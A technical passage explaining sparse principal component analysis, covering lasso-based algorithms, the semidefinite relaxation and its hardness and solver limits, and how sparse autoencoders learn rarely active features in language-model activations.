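4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the matrices stop changing.
5. Rescale each column of B to length 1. These are the sparse weights.

The penalties don't affect step 3 because they involve only B. When the columns of A are orthonormal, A affects the error only through the sum of the dot products between its columns and the matching columns of XᵀXB. Setting A = UVᵀ makes this sum as large as possible, which minimizes the error. With one component, the step rescales XᵀXβ to length 1. Up to a constant factor, XᵀXβ lists the covariance of each variable with the component's score. In the earlier two-variable example, the step gives the unit-length loadings (0.93, 0.37).

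Neither step can increase the criterion, so its value converges. Each step is easy to solve, but the criterion is not convex in A and B together, so the algorithm may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. According to Hu and colleagues, most sparse PCA methods share this limitation, and the exception is a semidefinite relaxation.

### What the covariance matrix leaves out

The table X enters the algorithm only through XᵀX, since each regression error equals

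(αⱼ − βⱼ)ᵀ XᵀX (αⱼ − βⱼ)

and step 3 uses XᵀXB. The covariance matrix is therefore enough. An analyst can find sparse components from a published correlation matrix without seeing a single row of data, as people have done with the pit props. Zou and Hastie, in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis*, the manual page for their software, accordingly let the user supply either the table or its covariance matrix. Their program also accepts a number of nonzero weights for each component in place of a penalty, an option that the original paper does not discuss. Once the program has computed XᵀX, extra rows cost nothing, so the algorithm copes well with very long tables of up to about a hundred columns.

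For the same reason, this kind of sparse PCA cannot distinguish sparse codes from dense ones. Suppose four examples have the scores (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) on two components, so that every example uses both. Four other examples have the scores (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41), so that each uses only one. In both sets, each component's scores have a variance of 1 and the two components' scores are uncorrelated. Data tables built from the two sets with the same loadings therefore have the same covariance matrix, and sparse PCA returns the same components for both. A penalty on the codes can distinguish the two sets because it applies to each example's scores individually.

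With thousands of columns, the covariance matrix becomes a burden. For 16,063 genes it has about 258 million entries, and the elastic-net regressions become expensive if many weights are to be nonzero. Zou and colleagues found a shortcut by letting λ grow without limit. The weights then shrink towards zero, but their proportions settle down, and only the proportions matter after rescaling. In this limit the squared penalty swamps the terms that link one variable's weight to another's. Each weight has its own small problem, which soft-thresholding solves:

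βⱼ = soft(XᵀXαⱼ, λ₁ⱼ/2)

where soft(z, c) soft-thresholds every entry of z by c. The price is that the method now judges each variable by its own covariance with the target Xαⱼ and no longer asks whether another variable already supplies the same information.

The shortcut also makes the method similar to the old practice of thresholding. On the first pass, αⱼ is a PCA weight vector, so XᵀXαⱼ is a multiple of it, and the formula soft-thresholds the PCA weights. Only later passes can make the result differ from thresholding, and the difference may be small. On a table of 144 samples and those 16,063 genes, Zou and colleagues found that the shortcut and plain thresholding selected sets of genes that differed by only about 2%.

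### Penalising the reconstruction

Shen and Huang also arrive at repeated thresholding, but from the reconstruction side. With t for the unit-length column of scores and v for the penalised loadings, their algorithm starts from the singular value decomposition and alternates two short steps:

v ← soft(Xᵀt, c), then t ← Xv / ‖Xv‖

The first step can solve for each loading separately because the error in a column depends only on that column's loading. Since t has length 1, the best loading without a penalty is the dot product of the column with t, and the L1 penalty soft-thresholds it. With c = 0, the two steps are a standard way to compute the singular value decomposition. Shen and Huang prefer to fix the number of zeros rather than c, so each pass sets that many of the smallest loadings to zero. They also offer hard thresholding, which doesn't shrink the loadings that remain nonzero.

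Shen and Huang's method handles duplicated columns differently from Zou and colleagues' regression, which can give the second copy a weight of zero merely because it is redundant. In Shen and Huang's first step, both copies have the same product with t and get the same loading, so at a given threshold either both drop out or neither does. A zero there means that the variable has little covariance with the component, not that it is redundant. The shortcut for many variables also gives copies the same loading. For one component, the shortcut is similar to Shen and Huang's algorithm, but it multiplies by XᵀX twice between thresholdings, while theirs multiplies by it once.

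Shen and Huang's method is much faster than Zou and colleagues', which fits a set of elastic-net regressions. On 100 simulated tables of 30 rows and ten columns, it took 1.4 seconds to find two components, while Zou and colleagues' method took 142.5. It was also more accurate in this test. The median angle between the estimated and true second vectors was 17 degrees for Shen and Huang's method with soft-thresholding, 24 for plain thresholding, and 29 for both Zou and colleagues' method and ordinary PCA. On the first vector, plain thresholding did better than Shen and Huang's soft-thresholding version, at 8 degrees against 11. The simulation favours Shen and Huang's method to some extent, because they generated the data from sparse eigenvectors, for which sparse weights and sparse loadings coincide. They also gave every sparse method the correct number of zeros.

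In these results, Zou and colleagues' method found the first component less accurately when it extracted only one component (28 degrees) than when it extracted two (14 degrees). Shen and Huang could not explain this. Their own method avoids the problem because it extracts components one at a time. However, Hu and colleagues point out that this procedure can miss the best pair of sparse components. In ordinary PCA the best pair always includes the best single component, but in sparse PCA it may not, and the procedure keeps the first component fixed when it looks for the second.

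### Ten variables from three factors

Zou and colleagues devised a small example in which thresholding picks the wrong variables. It has three hidden factors. V₁ has variance 290 and V₂ has variance 300, and they are independent. The third mixes them:

V₃ = −0.3V₁ + 0.925V₂ + noise of variance 1

which gives it a variance of 283.8. Ten observed variables copy the factors, each with its own noise of variance 1. X₁ to X₄ copy V₁, X₅ to X₈ copy V₂, and X₉ and X₁₀ copy V₃. Two factors thus account for nearly everything. Zou and colleagues argue that the ideal sparse components would use X₅ to X₈ for V₂ and X₁ to X₄ for V₁. They told each method to keep four variables per component and gave it the exact covariance matrix.

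Sparse PCA with λ = 0 found this answer, with weights of 0.5 on X₅ to X₈ in the first component and 0.5 on X₁ to X₄ in the second. SCoTLASS has the same solution at t = 2. Thresholding got the second component right, but its first component used X₇, X₈, X₉ and X₁₀.

The first component of ordinary PCA explains the mistake. With the signs reversed for convenience, its weights are −0.116 on each of X₁ to X₄, 0.395 on each of X₅ to X₈, and 0.401 on X₉ and X₁₀. Thresholding takes X₉ and X₁₀ first and then has room for only two of the four tied variables. A PCA weight is proportional to the variable's covariance with the component's score, so the covariances show where the narrow lead of X₉ and X₁₀ comes from:

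| Covariance with | X₁ to X₄ | X₅ to X₈ | X₉ and X₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the full first component | −204 | 697 | 707 |
| the same without X₁ to X₄ | −70 | 697 | 666 |
| the thresholded component (X₇ to X₁₀) | −88 | 577–578 | 562 |

V₃ correlates at 0.95 with V₂, so X₉ and X₁₀ have almost as much covariance with the component as X₅ to X₈ do. V₃ also contains a little of V₁ with a negative sign, and so does the component, through its small weights on X₁ to X₄. This adds about 40 to the covariance of X₉ and X₁₀ with the component, which makes their weights larger in size than those of X₅ to X₈. Thresholding then deletes X₁ to X₄ but keeps the ranking that they produced. Thresholding is safer for the second component because the weights on X₁ to X₄ are 0.478 in size and the next largest are only 0.145.

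Repeating the calculation corrects the error. The last row of the table gives the covariances after one round of thresholding, and X₅ to X₈ rank above X₉ and X₁₀. Shen and Huang drew random samples of 5,000 rows from the example and set the methods to choose four variables. Their hard-thresholding method, which recalculates the covariances on every pass, chose X₅ to X₈ every time. Plain thresholding kept X₉ and X₁₀, but the other two variables differed between samples. They were X₆ and X₇ in one sample and X₅ and X₈ in another.

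Shen and Huang doubt, however, that four is the right number of variables per component. The true covariance matrix has no sparse eigenvectors, so the data don't determine that number. When Shen and Huang chose the number of zeros based on how fast the explained variance fell, the first component kept six variables, with loadings of about 0.41 on X₅ to X₈ and 0.40 on X₉ and X₁₀. This component and a second one on X₁ to X₄ together explained 98.5% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the two four-variable components.

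Part of this disagreement comes from the difference between weights and loadings. If the first component has weights of 0.5 on X₅ to X₈ only, the loadings that best rebuild the variables from its score are 0.50 for those four, 0.46 for X₉ and X₁₀, and zero for X₁ to X₄. Zou and colleagues' weights indicate that the score doesn't need X₉ and X₁₀, but a reader who wants to know which variables rise and fall with the component would still have to include them.

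## Sparse PCA as a semidefinite programme

The lasso methods penalise the size of the weights, but what people usually want to limit is how many there are. For one component, the exact problem is to maximise

xᵀΣx subject to ‖x‖₂ = 1 and ‖x‖₀ ≤ k

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, ‖x‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in the weight vector x, and k is now the maximum cardinality allowed, not the number of components. If the k variables are known in advance, the problem is just ordinary PCA on those k columns, so the difficulty is in choosing them. A computer can try all 1,287 ways to choose 5 of the 13 pit-prop measurements, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 variables out of 1,000, which is too many to try.

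### Why the exact problem is hard

The problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast algorithm for every instance would also give fast algorithms for a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. Magdon-Ismail (2015) gives a short proof in *NP-Hardness and Inapproximability of Sparse PCA*, starting from the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains K points that are all linked to one another. The network can be written as a matrix with a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and the task is then to find the best vector with at most K nonzero entries. The largest eigenvalue of a K-by-K submatrix is K − 1 if all its points are linked and smaller if any link is missing. For three points, a triangle gives 2 and a chain gives 1.41. The best value therefore reaches K − 1 only if the network contains a clique of size K.

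This matrix is not a covariance matrix, because its diagonal is zero. *Do Semidefinite Relaxations Solve Sparse PCA up to the Information Limit?* (Krauthgamer, Nadler and Vilenchik, 2015) therefore adds p to every diagonal entry, which raises the variance of every unit vector by p and leaves their ranking by variance unchanged.

Sparse PCA is hard even to approximate. *On the Worst-Case Approximability of Sparse PCA* (Chan, Papailliopoulos and Rubinstein, 2015) proves that getting within some small constant fraction of the best variance is NP-hard. Under a stronger assumption, no fast algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of it. The best guarantee known to Del Pia and Zhou (2025), in *A Randomized Algorithm for Sparse PCA based on the Basic SDP Relaxation*, is a factor of √k or the cube root of p, whichever is smaller. With k = 25 and many variables, that guarantees only a fifth of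 the best variance. These results all concern worst-case covariance matrices, and real ones are often much easier.

Requiring several components to be perpendicular adds a separate difficulty. The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) each have two nonzero entries. The standard way to make the second perpendicular to the first is to subtract half of the first, which gives (−0.5, 0.5, 1), with no zeros left. In *Sparse PCA with Overlapping Supports*, Del Pia and Zhou (2026) show that finding just two such components is NP-hard even when the covariance matrix has rank 2. For one component and a fixed rank, the problem has an exact polynomial-time algorithm. For a fixed rank and a fixed number of components, they also give an algorithm that gets within any chosen relative error ε of the best solution, in time polynomial in the problem size and 1/ε.

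### From a vector to a matrix

d'Aspremont, El Ghaoui and colleagues, in *A Direct Formulation for Sparse PCA Using Semidefinite Programming*, a method they first presented in 2004, replace the exact problem with a convex one. They do so in three steps:

1. Replace the vector x by the p-by-p matrix X = xxᵀ, whose entries are the products xᵢxⱼ. The variance becomes Tr(ΣX), the sum of all the products ΣᵢⱼXᵢⱼ, which is linear in X. The diagonal of X sums to 1 because x has length 1. X also has rank one and is *positive semidefinite*, which means that vᵀXv is never negative. If x has at most k nonzero entries, X has at most k².
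2. Replace the limit on the number of nonzero entries by a limit on their total size, Σᵢⱼ|Xᵢⱼ| ≤ k. This total is (|x₁| + … + |x_p|)², and the absolute entries of a unit vector with k nonzero entries add up to at most √k.
3. Drop the requirement that X have rank one.

The remaining problem is to maximise Tr(ΣX) over positive semidefinite matrices X with Tr(X) = 1 and Σᵢⱼ|Xᵢⱼ| ≤ k. This is a *semidefinite programme*, a type of convex problem that general-purpose software can solve in polynomial time.

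After the first two steps, the problem is SCoTLASS with t = √k and still has local peaks. The third step removes them. In the earlier SCoTLASS example with t = 1.2, the two peaks were at (0.97, 0.23) and (0.23, 0.97), each with a variance of 1.22. The average of the matrices for these two vectors has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.22 off it. This average meets the limit of t² = 1.44 and also has a variance of 1.22, so there is no longer a dip between the two solutions.

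Every feasible vector in the exact problem corresponds to a feasible matrix in the relaxed problem with the same variance. The optimum of the relaxed problem is therefore an upper bound on the optimum of the exact one. If the bound is 10 and a sparse vector has a variance of 9.8, no other vector with the same cardinality can improve on it by more than about 2%. The lasso methods in the previous section do not provide such a bound.

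The bound can be loose. Bertsimas, Cory-Wright and Pauphilet (2020) report in *Solving Large-Scale Sparse PCA to Certifiable (Near) Optimality* that the optimum after the first two steps is always less than four times the exact one, but finding it is NP-hard. The third step makes the problem tractable but weakens the guarantee. According to Del Pia and Zhou, the bound is then at most k times the exact optimum.

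### The penalised form and its dual

As with the lasso, a penalty can take the place of the limit:

maximise Tr(ΣX) − ρ Σᵢⱼ|Xᵢⱼ|, subject to Tr(X) = 1 and X positive semidefinite

where ρ > 0 controls the sparsity. To see what the penalty does, let U be a symmetric matrix whose entries lie between −ρ and ρ. The smallest possible value of UᵢⱼXᵢⱼ is −ρ|Xᵢⱼ|, so the penalised objective equals the minimum of Tr((Σ + U)X) over all such U. Convexity allows the maximum over X and the minimum over U to change places. For a fixed U, the best X puts everything on the leading eigenvector of Σ + U, and its value is the largest eigenvalue. This gives the dual problem:

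minimise λmax(Σ + U), subject to |Uᵢⱼ| ≤ ρ for all i and j

d'Aspremont and colleagues interpret U as noise. Suppose that every entry of the covariance matrix may be wrong by up to ρ. The penalised problem then looks for the component with the greatest variance under the least favourable errors, and the dual finds those errors. This gives ρ a meaning that the lasso penalty lacks, and one could set it from the sampling error of the covariances. The penalty on the diagonal has no influence on which variables enter, because the diagonal entries of X are never negative and always sum to 1. It costs exactly ρ whatever X is.

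A case with two variables can be solved by hand. Let the variances be 1.2 and 1, the covariance 0.3, and ρ = 0.4. Noise of up to 0.4 per entry can cancel the covariance. If U has −0.4 on its diagonal and −0.3 off it, Σ + U has 0.8 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its largest eigenvalue is 0.8. The weights (1, 0) also give the penalised problem a value of 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. They are optimal because the dual value is an upper bound and they reach it. The component is the first variable alone, and its variance is 1.2 out of a total of 2.2, compared with 1.42 for the first component of ordinary PCA.

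A smaller ρ only reduces the covariance, and both variables stay in:

| ρ | Covariance left in Σ + U | Weights | Variance of the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary PCA) | 0.3 | (0.81, 0.58) | 1.416 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | (0.85, 0.53) | 1.413 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | (0.92, 0.38) | 1.383 |
| 0.4 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1.200 |

With two variables, then, the method soft-thresholds the covariance and runs PCA on the result. The second variable drops out once ρ reaches 0.3. (Using the best loadings, the first variable also reconstructs a little of the second, so the explained variance as defined earlier is 1.275 out of 2.2, or 58%.)

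### Reading off a vector

The solution is a matrix, but the analyst needs a vector of weights. At the optimum, every column of X is either zero or an eigenvector of Σ + U with the largest eigenvalue, and Uᵢⱼ is −ρ times the sign of Xᵢⱼ wherever Xᵢⱼ is not zero. (The original paper has the opposite sign in this condition, which Zhang, d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui (2018) correct in *Sparse PCA*.) If only one direction has the largest eigenvalue, X must have rank one, so it also solves the problem with the rank condition, and its leading eigenvector gives the weights.

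If several directions tie, X may be a mixture. In that case, d'Aspremont and colleagues keep only its leading eigenvector, but they warn that it may be less sparse than X. For example, the leading eigenvector of the averaged matrix from the SCoTLASS example is (0.71, 0.71), which is the ordinary PCA solution and breaks the limit that the matrix satisfies.

Even a rank-one solution may have more than k nonzero weights, because the constraint limits their total size rather than their number. Del Pia and Zhou therefore use X only to choose the variables. One option is to take the k variables with the largest diagonal entries in X and run ordinary PCA on those columns. They also draw random sets of variables and keep the best result. A variable's chance of being drawn rises with the square root of its diagonal entry in X and with its own variance. With enough draws, the variance of the best result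 is very likely to be at least 1/k of the optimum. That guarantee is weak, but on real datasets the method often matched the best solution found by any competing method.

### Deflation

To find the next component, d'Aspremont and colleagues subtract the first from the covariance matrix,

Σ₂ = Σ − (xᵀΣx) xxᵀ

and solve the problem again with Σ₂. This is called *deflation*. If x is an eigenvector, it removes the component cleanly. A sparse x usually isn't one, and then the subtraction can leave something that is no longer a covariance matrix. In the two-variable case with x = (1, 0), the first variable's variance falls from 1.2 to 0, but its covariance with the second is still 0.3. The mixture 0.96x₁ − 0.27x₂ then has a variance of −0.08, which is impossible for real data.

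Regressing the variables on the component's score and subtracting the predictions avoids this. The first variable is left with a variance of 0 and the second with 0.925, and there is no covariance between them. Zhang and colleagues note that there is no natural way to deflate when the components are not orthogonal, and that the options trade variance against orthogonality and sparsity.

In ordinary PCA, deflation ends when the matrix is zero, but with sparse components the matrix may never reach zero. d'Aspremont and colleagues suggest stopping when every remaining entry is smaller than ρ, because under the noise interpretation such a matrix is indistinguishable from zero. Alternatively, the analyst can force each new component to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, which limits the number of components to p.

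### What the first experiments showed

On the ten-variable example from the previous section, with k = 4, the relaxation gave the same components as Zou and colleagues' method and SCoTLASS. To see how k relates to the actual number of nonzero weights, d'Aspremont and colleagues generated 50 random 10-by-10 matrices, each with a strong added component on five of the ten variables. They solved the relaxation for every k from 1 to 10 and counted the nonzero entries in the leading eigenvector. The count was close to k + 1 on average, especially near the true value of five, and with k = 4 it was always five. They tested only one kind of matrix, so an analyst who needs an exact number of nonzero weights should check the count.

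D'Aspremont and colleagues also analysed the activity of 500 genes in samples from four known classes. Three ordinary principal components had 1,500 nonzero weights in total, while the three sparse ones had 14 (6, 4 and 4). On a scatter plot, the sparse components separated the classes slightly less distinctly than the ordinary ones. The researchers compared the plots by eye and did not examine whether the selected genes made biological sense. Very few genes can therefore preserve most of the visible grouping, but other genes might do so equally well.

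In a third experiment, they timed the algorithm on random problems with 100 to 800 variables. It always reached a precision of 0.001 within 60,000 iterations, and the running time grew roughly with the cube of the number of variables.

### How many rows recovery takes

If the data contain a sparse component, whether a method can find it depends on the number of rows n, the number of columns p and the cardinality k. Amini and Wainwright (2009), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Semidefinite Relaxations for Sparse Principal Components*, study data in which each row is a random multiple of a sparse vector plus noise. In the simplest version, the noise has variance 1 in every column, and the sparse vector has k nonzero entries of equal size. The vector adds a total variance of β, spread evenly across its k variables, so those variables have variance 1 + β/k and the others have variance 1.

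A crude method is to keep the k columns with the largest variances in the sample. A sample variance is off by something like 1/√n, and the largest error among p columns is of order √(log p / n). The gap of β/k must exceed this, so n must grow like k² log p. Amini and Wainwright prove that this is indeed the point where the method switches from failure to success. They also prove a limit for every possible method, including a search through all sets of k columns. If n is below

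((1 + β)/β²) · k log(p − k)

any method gets the set wrong at least half the time. The crude method therefore needs about k times as many rows as the theoretical minimum.

Amini and Wainwright found that the relaxation could close this gap if its solution has rank one. In that case, a number of rows proportional to k log(p − k) is enough for the relaxation to find the right variables with the right signs. However, they could guarantee a rank-one solution only with as many rows as the crude method needs, and their proof requires k to grow no faster than log p.

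Krauthgamer and colleagues showed that the condition fails in the cases where the relaxation is needed. When rows and columns grow in proportion and β is at most √(p/n), the relaxation cannot recover the component once k exceeds a constant times √n. If there are also more than 20 columns per row, its solution does not have rank one. In their simulations, the relaxation did about as well as picking the columns with the largest variances. If β is above √(p/n) and columns outnumber rows, there is little need for the relaxation, because the k largest weights of ordinary PCA already identify the right variables almost up to the theoretical limit.

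This helps explain why Amini and Wainwright's simulations looked favourable. They used β = 3 and at most 300 columns, so the signal counts as strong with more than 33 rows. The simulations can therefore hardly have tested the difficult case.

With 10,000 rows, 10,000 columns and a weak signal, an exhaustive search could in principle recover a component with around 1,000 nonzero weights, ignoring constants, while the known fast methods work only up to around 100. Krauthgamer and colleagues conjecture that no fast algorithm can do fundamentally better. Related work supports this by showing that a fast method for detecting such components would also find small cliques hidden in random networks, which computer scientists believe is hard. A much simpler method also reaches the √n level. It sets the small entries of the covariance matrix to zero and takes the leading eigenvector of the result.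 Yash Deshpande and Andrea Montanari later proved that a variant of this method succeeds.

These limits are most serious for tables with few rows, as in genetics. A language model can supply millions of rows for a layer with a few thousand dimensions, so the sample covariance matrix is close to the true one, and the obstacle is instead the size of the matrix.

### How large a problem the solvers can handle

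The memory used by general-purpose solvers for semidefinite programmes grows with the sixth power of p, and Bertsimas and colleagues put the solvers' practical limit at about 300 variables. d'Aspremont and colleagues' algorithm uses far less memory because it solves a smoothed version of the dual with a gradient method. Each iteration computes the eigenvalues of a p-by-p matrix, which takes order p³ operations, and the number of iterations grows like p√(log p)/ε, where ε is the permitted error in the optimal value. The total for one component is therefore of order p⁴√(log p)/ε. Going from 800 variables to a layer with 4,096 dimensions multiplies this bound by about 770, or the running time by about 130 if the cubic growth in their experiment continues.

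Newer hardware and algorithms have made the relaxation much faster to solve. Del Pia and Zhou solve it approximately for 2,000 variables in under six seconds on a graphics processor. At that rate, computing 100 components by deflation would take about ten minutes.

Exact solvers have also improved. The first, from 2006, could handle at most 40 variables, and a 2019 method by Lauren Berk and Dimitris Bertsimas reached 250. Both use *branch and bound*, which includes or excludes one variable at a time and computes an upper bound on the variance that any choice of the remaining variables could achieve. If that bound is below the variance of the best solution found so far, the solver discards all those choices. One bound that is quick to compute is the matrix's largest row sum of absolute values, which its largest eigenvalue never exceeds. For the two-variable case, this gives 1.5, against a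 true value of 1.42.

Bertsimas and colleagues combine bounds of this kind with another exact method, which they say works at the scale of choosing 5 variables out of 300. For larger problems, they solve a relaxation and round the result to k variables. To save time, they replace the semidefinite condition with the weaker requirement that Xᵢⱼ² ≤ XᵢᵢXⱼⱼ for each pair of variables. The table below gives some of their results on real datasets. A gap is the most that the solution could fall short of the optimum, measured from the upper bound.

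| Variables | k | Exact method, limit of 10 minutes | Relaxation and rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 5 | solved in 0.2 seconds | gap of 0.07% in 0.7 seconds |
| 101 | 20 | gap of 12% | gap of 3.3% in 2 seconds |
| 274 | 10 | gap of 2.9% | gap of 3.0% in 26 seconds |
| 1,300 | 10 | solved in 4 minutes | gap of 0.6% in 4 minutes |
| 1,300 | 20 | gap of 36% | gap of 13% in 16 minutes |
| 5,000 | 20 | not attempted | gap of 7.2% in 37 minutes |
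| 6,000 | 20 | not attempted | gap of 0.1% in 53 minutes |

They ran the last two problems on a machine with 600 GB of memory, which was not enough for more than 8,000 variables, and left out some constraints to save memory. The number of variables is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, because the exact method solved a problem with 1,300 variables and k = 10 but not one with 101 variables and k = 20. Results also vary within a dataset. With k = 10, the gap was 54% on 4,000 columns of one dataset and 2.2% on all 5,000.

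A large gap doesn't prove that the solution is poor, since the bound may be loose. But fast methods that give no bound sometimes miss the optimum. Bertsimas and colleagues cite a comparison of seven such methods on 14 problems, in which none found the optimum every time.

Zhang and colleagues make the problem smaller before solving it. If the objective subtracts a fixed penalty ρ for each nonzero weight, a variable with a variance below ρ can never add enough explained variance to offset the penalty, so they can delete it without changing the solution. This matters for text, where most words are rare and so have low variance. One of their datasets has 86,500 distinct tokens, and its full covariance matrix would have about 7.5 billion entries.

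*Efficient Sparse PCA via Block-Diagonalization* (2024) approximates the covariance matrix by one that splits into blocks of variables, with no covariance between blocks. An optimal sparse component of such a matrix lies within a single block, so the solver can handle each block separately. With 1,000 variables in 100 blocks of ten and k = 5, an exhaustive search takes about 100 million times less work than on the whole matrix. The approximation introduces error by ignoring some covariances, so the method suits data whose variables fall into groups.

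*Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) relaxes the cardinality constraint instead. If some vector with k nonzero entries has a large variance, the algorithm finds a vector that also has a large variance but may have more than k nonzero entries. The running time grows as the square of the number of variables times k^O(log k), so for small k the algorithm takes little longer than reading the covariance matrix.

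## How a sparse autoencoder learns components that are rarely active

The lasso and semidefinite methods need only the covariance matrix of the data. A sparse autoencoder trains on the examples themselves, without computing that matrix. It adjusts its parameters after each small random batch, so what it learns depends on how well a few components can reconstruct each example.

### One example through the network

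Take data with two input dimensions and three features, which are the unit vectors at 15°, 135° and 255° in the plane. Each example is exactly one of the three, with equal probability. The autoencoder has three latents, no offsets and a penalty of λ = 0.1. Its encoder rows and decoder columns all start 20° away from the features, at 35°, 155° and 275°. The example at 15° is x = (0.97, 0.26), and it passes through as follows:

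1. The encoder multiplies x by each row of E, which gives 0.94, −0.77 and −0.17.
2. The ReLU replaces the negative values with zero. The code is z = (0.94, 0, 0).
3. The decoder multiplies its first column, (0.82, 0.57), by 0.94. The reconstruction is (0.77, 0.54).
4. The squared error is 0.117 and the L1 penalty is 0.094, so the loss is 0.211.
5. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the first decoder column turns from 35° to about 31°. The first encoder row also changes slightly, and the code for this example drops from 0.94 to 0.93.

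The code drops because 0.94 already gave the best reconstruction for a column at 35°, so only the penalty acts on the encoder at this step. The second and third latents do not change, since a ReLU at zero passes no gradient. Each latent therefore learns only from the examples that activate it. The first latent responds only to examples at 15°, and after many steps its decoder column points to 15°.

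Its code settles at 0.95 instead of 1 because the L1 penalty soft-thresholds it, by λ/2 in this example. The encoder row stays near 35° because it already gives a positive value for the first feature and negative values for the other two. Even in this simple case, a trained latent's weights and loadings can point in different directions.

Real training repeats these steps on a much larger scale. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on a 768-dimensional layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They allowed 40 active latents per token and used 512 million tokens in batches of 2,048, or 250,000 updates.

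### What the covariance matrix cannot show

The three features average to zero, and their covariance matrix is half the identity, so the variance in every direction is 0.5, or 50% of the total. All pairs of perpendicular directions are therefore equally good solutions for ordinary PCA. Adding an L1 penalty on the weights makes the coordinate axes the best solution, because the absolute entries of a unit vector have the smallest sum when only one of them is nonzero.

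| Example | Score on first axis | Score on second axis | Code with latents at the three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.97 | 0.26 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 135° | −0.71 | 0.71 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 255° | −0.26 | −0.97 | (0, 0, 1) |

Sparse PCA thus returns two components with one nonzero weight each, which together explain all the variance. This fully meets sparse PCA's criteria, but neither component corresponds to a feature, and both are active on every example. The autoencoder also explains all the variance, or slightly less with an L1 penalty, but has only one active latent per example.

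A better solver would not help sparse PCA here, because the covariance matrix stays the same when the three features are rotated by any angle. It would also be the same for a round Gaussian cloud of equal variance, which has no special directions. The covariance matrix contains only second moments, which are averages of products of two variables. The third moments do depend on the features' directions. The average cube of the projections onto a direction at angle θ is ¼ cos 3(θ − 15°), which is largest at the directions of the three features, 15°, 135° and 255°.

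The autoencoder's penalty on the codes favours the features. When the latents match the features, the absolute values of the codes add up to 1 on every example, while the absolute values of the scores on the two axes add up to 1.22 or 1.41. The autoencoder does not compute third moments either.

### From image patches to language models

The idea predates its use on language models. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied *sparse coding*, a form of dictionary learning, to small patches of natural images. The learned directions resembled the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

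In 2023 two groups, one led by Hoagy Cunningham and the other by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, used sparse autoencoders to separate features that language models appeared to hold in superposition. A year later, researchers at OpenAI trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024, *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*).

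### How current designs choose the active latents

The drop from 1 to 0.95 in the example is called *shrinkage*. It is about the same for every active code, so weak features lose a larger share of their size. A feature of size 0.1 would get a code of 0.05. Much of the later work on architecture tries to keep codes sparse without this side effect.

*AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) defines the main designs. Gated autoencoders use one part of the encoder to decide which latents are active and another to set their sizes, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first part. TopK autoencoders have no penalty and keep the k largest values on each example, so k is now the number of active latents. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and leaves any value above the threshold unchanged. The table shows what several rules, including AbsTopK, do to the same five encoder outputs. AbsTopK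 is a variant of TopK that selects by absolute value and keeps the sign.

| Rule | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an offset of −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AbsTopK with k = 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |

A JumpReLU threshold is hard to train directly because moving it slightly leaves the output unchanged on almost every example, which makes the gradient zero there. Training instead uses an approximate gradient, usually with a penalty on the number of active latents.

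TopK uses the same number of latents for a comma as for a difficult technical term. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so k is only an average. After training, a single threshold replaces the comparison within the batch. Yao and colleagues adjust k directly. They had a language model rate the complexity of texts from 0 to 10, fitted a linear model to predict that rating from the activations, and used the prediction to set k. On Pythia-160M, k ranged from 103 for the simplest texts in their illustration to 394 for the most complex.

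Matryoshka autoencoders train a series of nested dictionaries. The smallest contains the first few latents and has to reconstruct the input using only those. Each larger dictionary adds more latents, up to the full set. This design is meant for data with both general and specific features, which cause a problem described below.

Nelson and colleagues call TopK the most popular choice at present, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, regard BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art. With any of these methods, a latent that no example activates receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it stays dead. The usual remedy is to add a loss term that trains the dead latents. Nelson and colleagues also initialize the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder and the offset at the data's geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to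 all the examples.

### A factor that is always present

Sparse codes suit features that are usually absent. Suppose instead that the data vary along a single line, and the position t along it is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. PCA describes this with one component whose score can be positive or negative. Practically every example has a nonzero t, so the data have no underlying sparsity that a penalty on the codes could help recover.

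A ReLU autoencoder's codes can't be negative, so it needs two latents with opposite decoder columns, one for each half of the line. Each is active on half the examples. A single latent could represent nearly the whole line if the offset shifted it upwards, but the penalty would be much larger. With a shift of 2, the latent is active on 98% of the examples and its average code is 2.0, while the codes of the two opposite latents add up to 0.8 on average.

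*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) solves the one-dimensional case for any distribution. When the penalty is small, one latent is enough if the variable is at its minimum on more than half the examples. If not, the best solution has two opposite latents, and adding more doesn't improve it. This is because the best offset is the median. When most examples are at the minimum, the median is too, so all the variation is above it.

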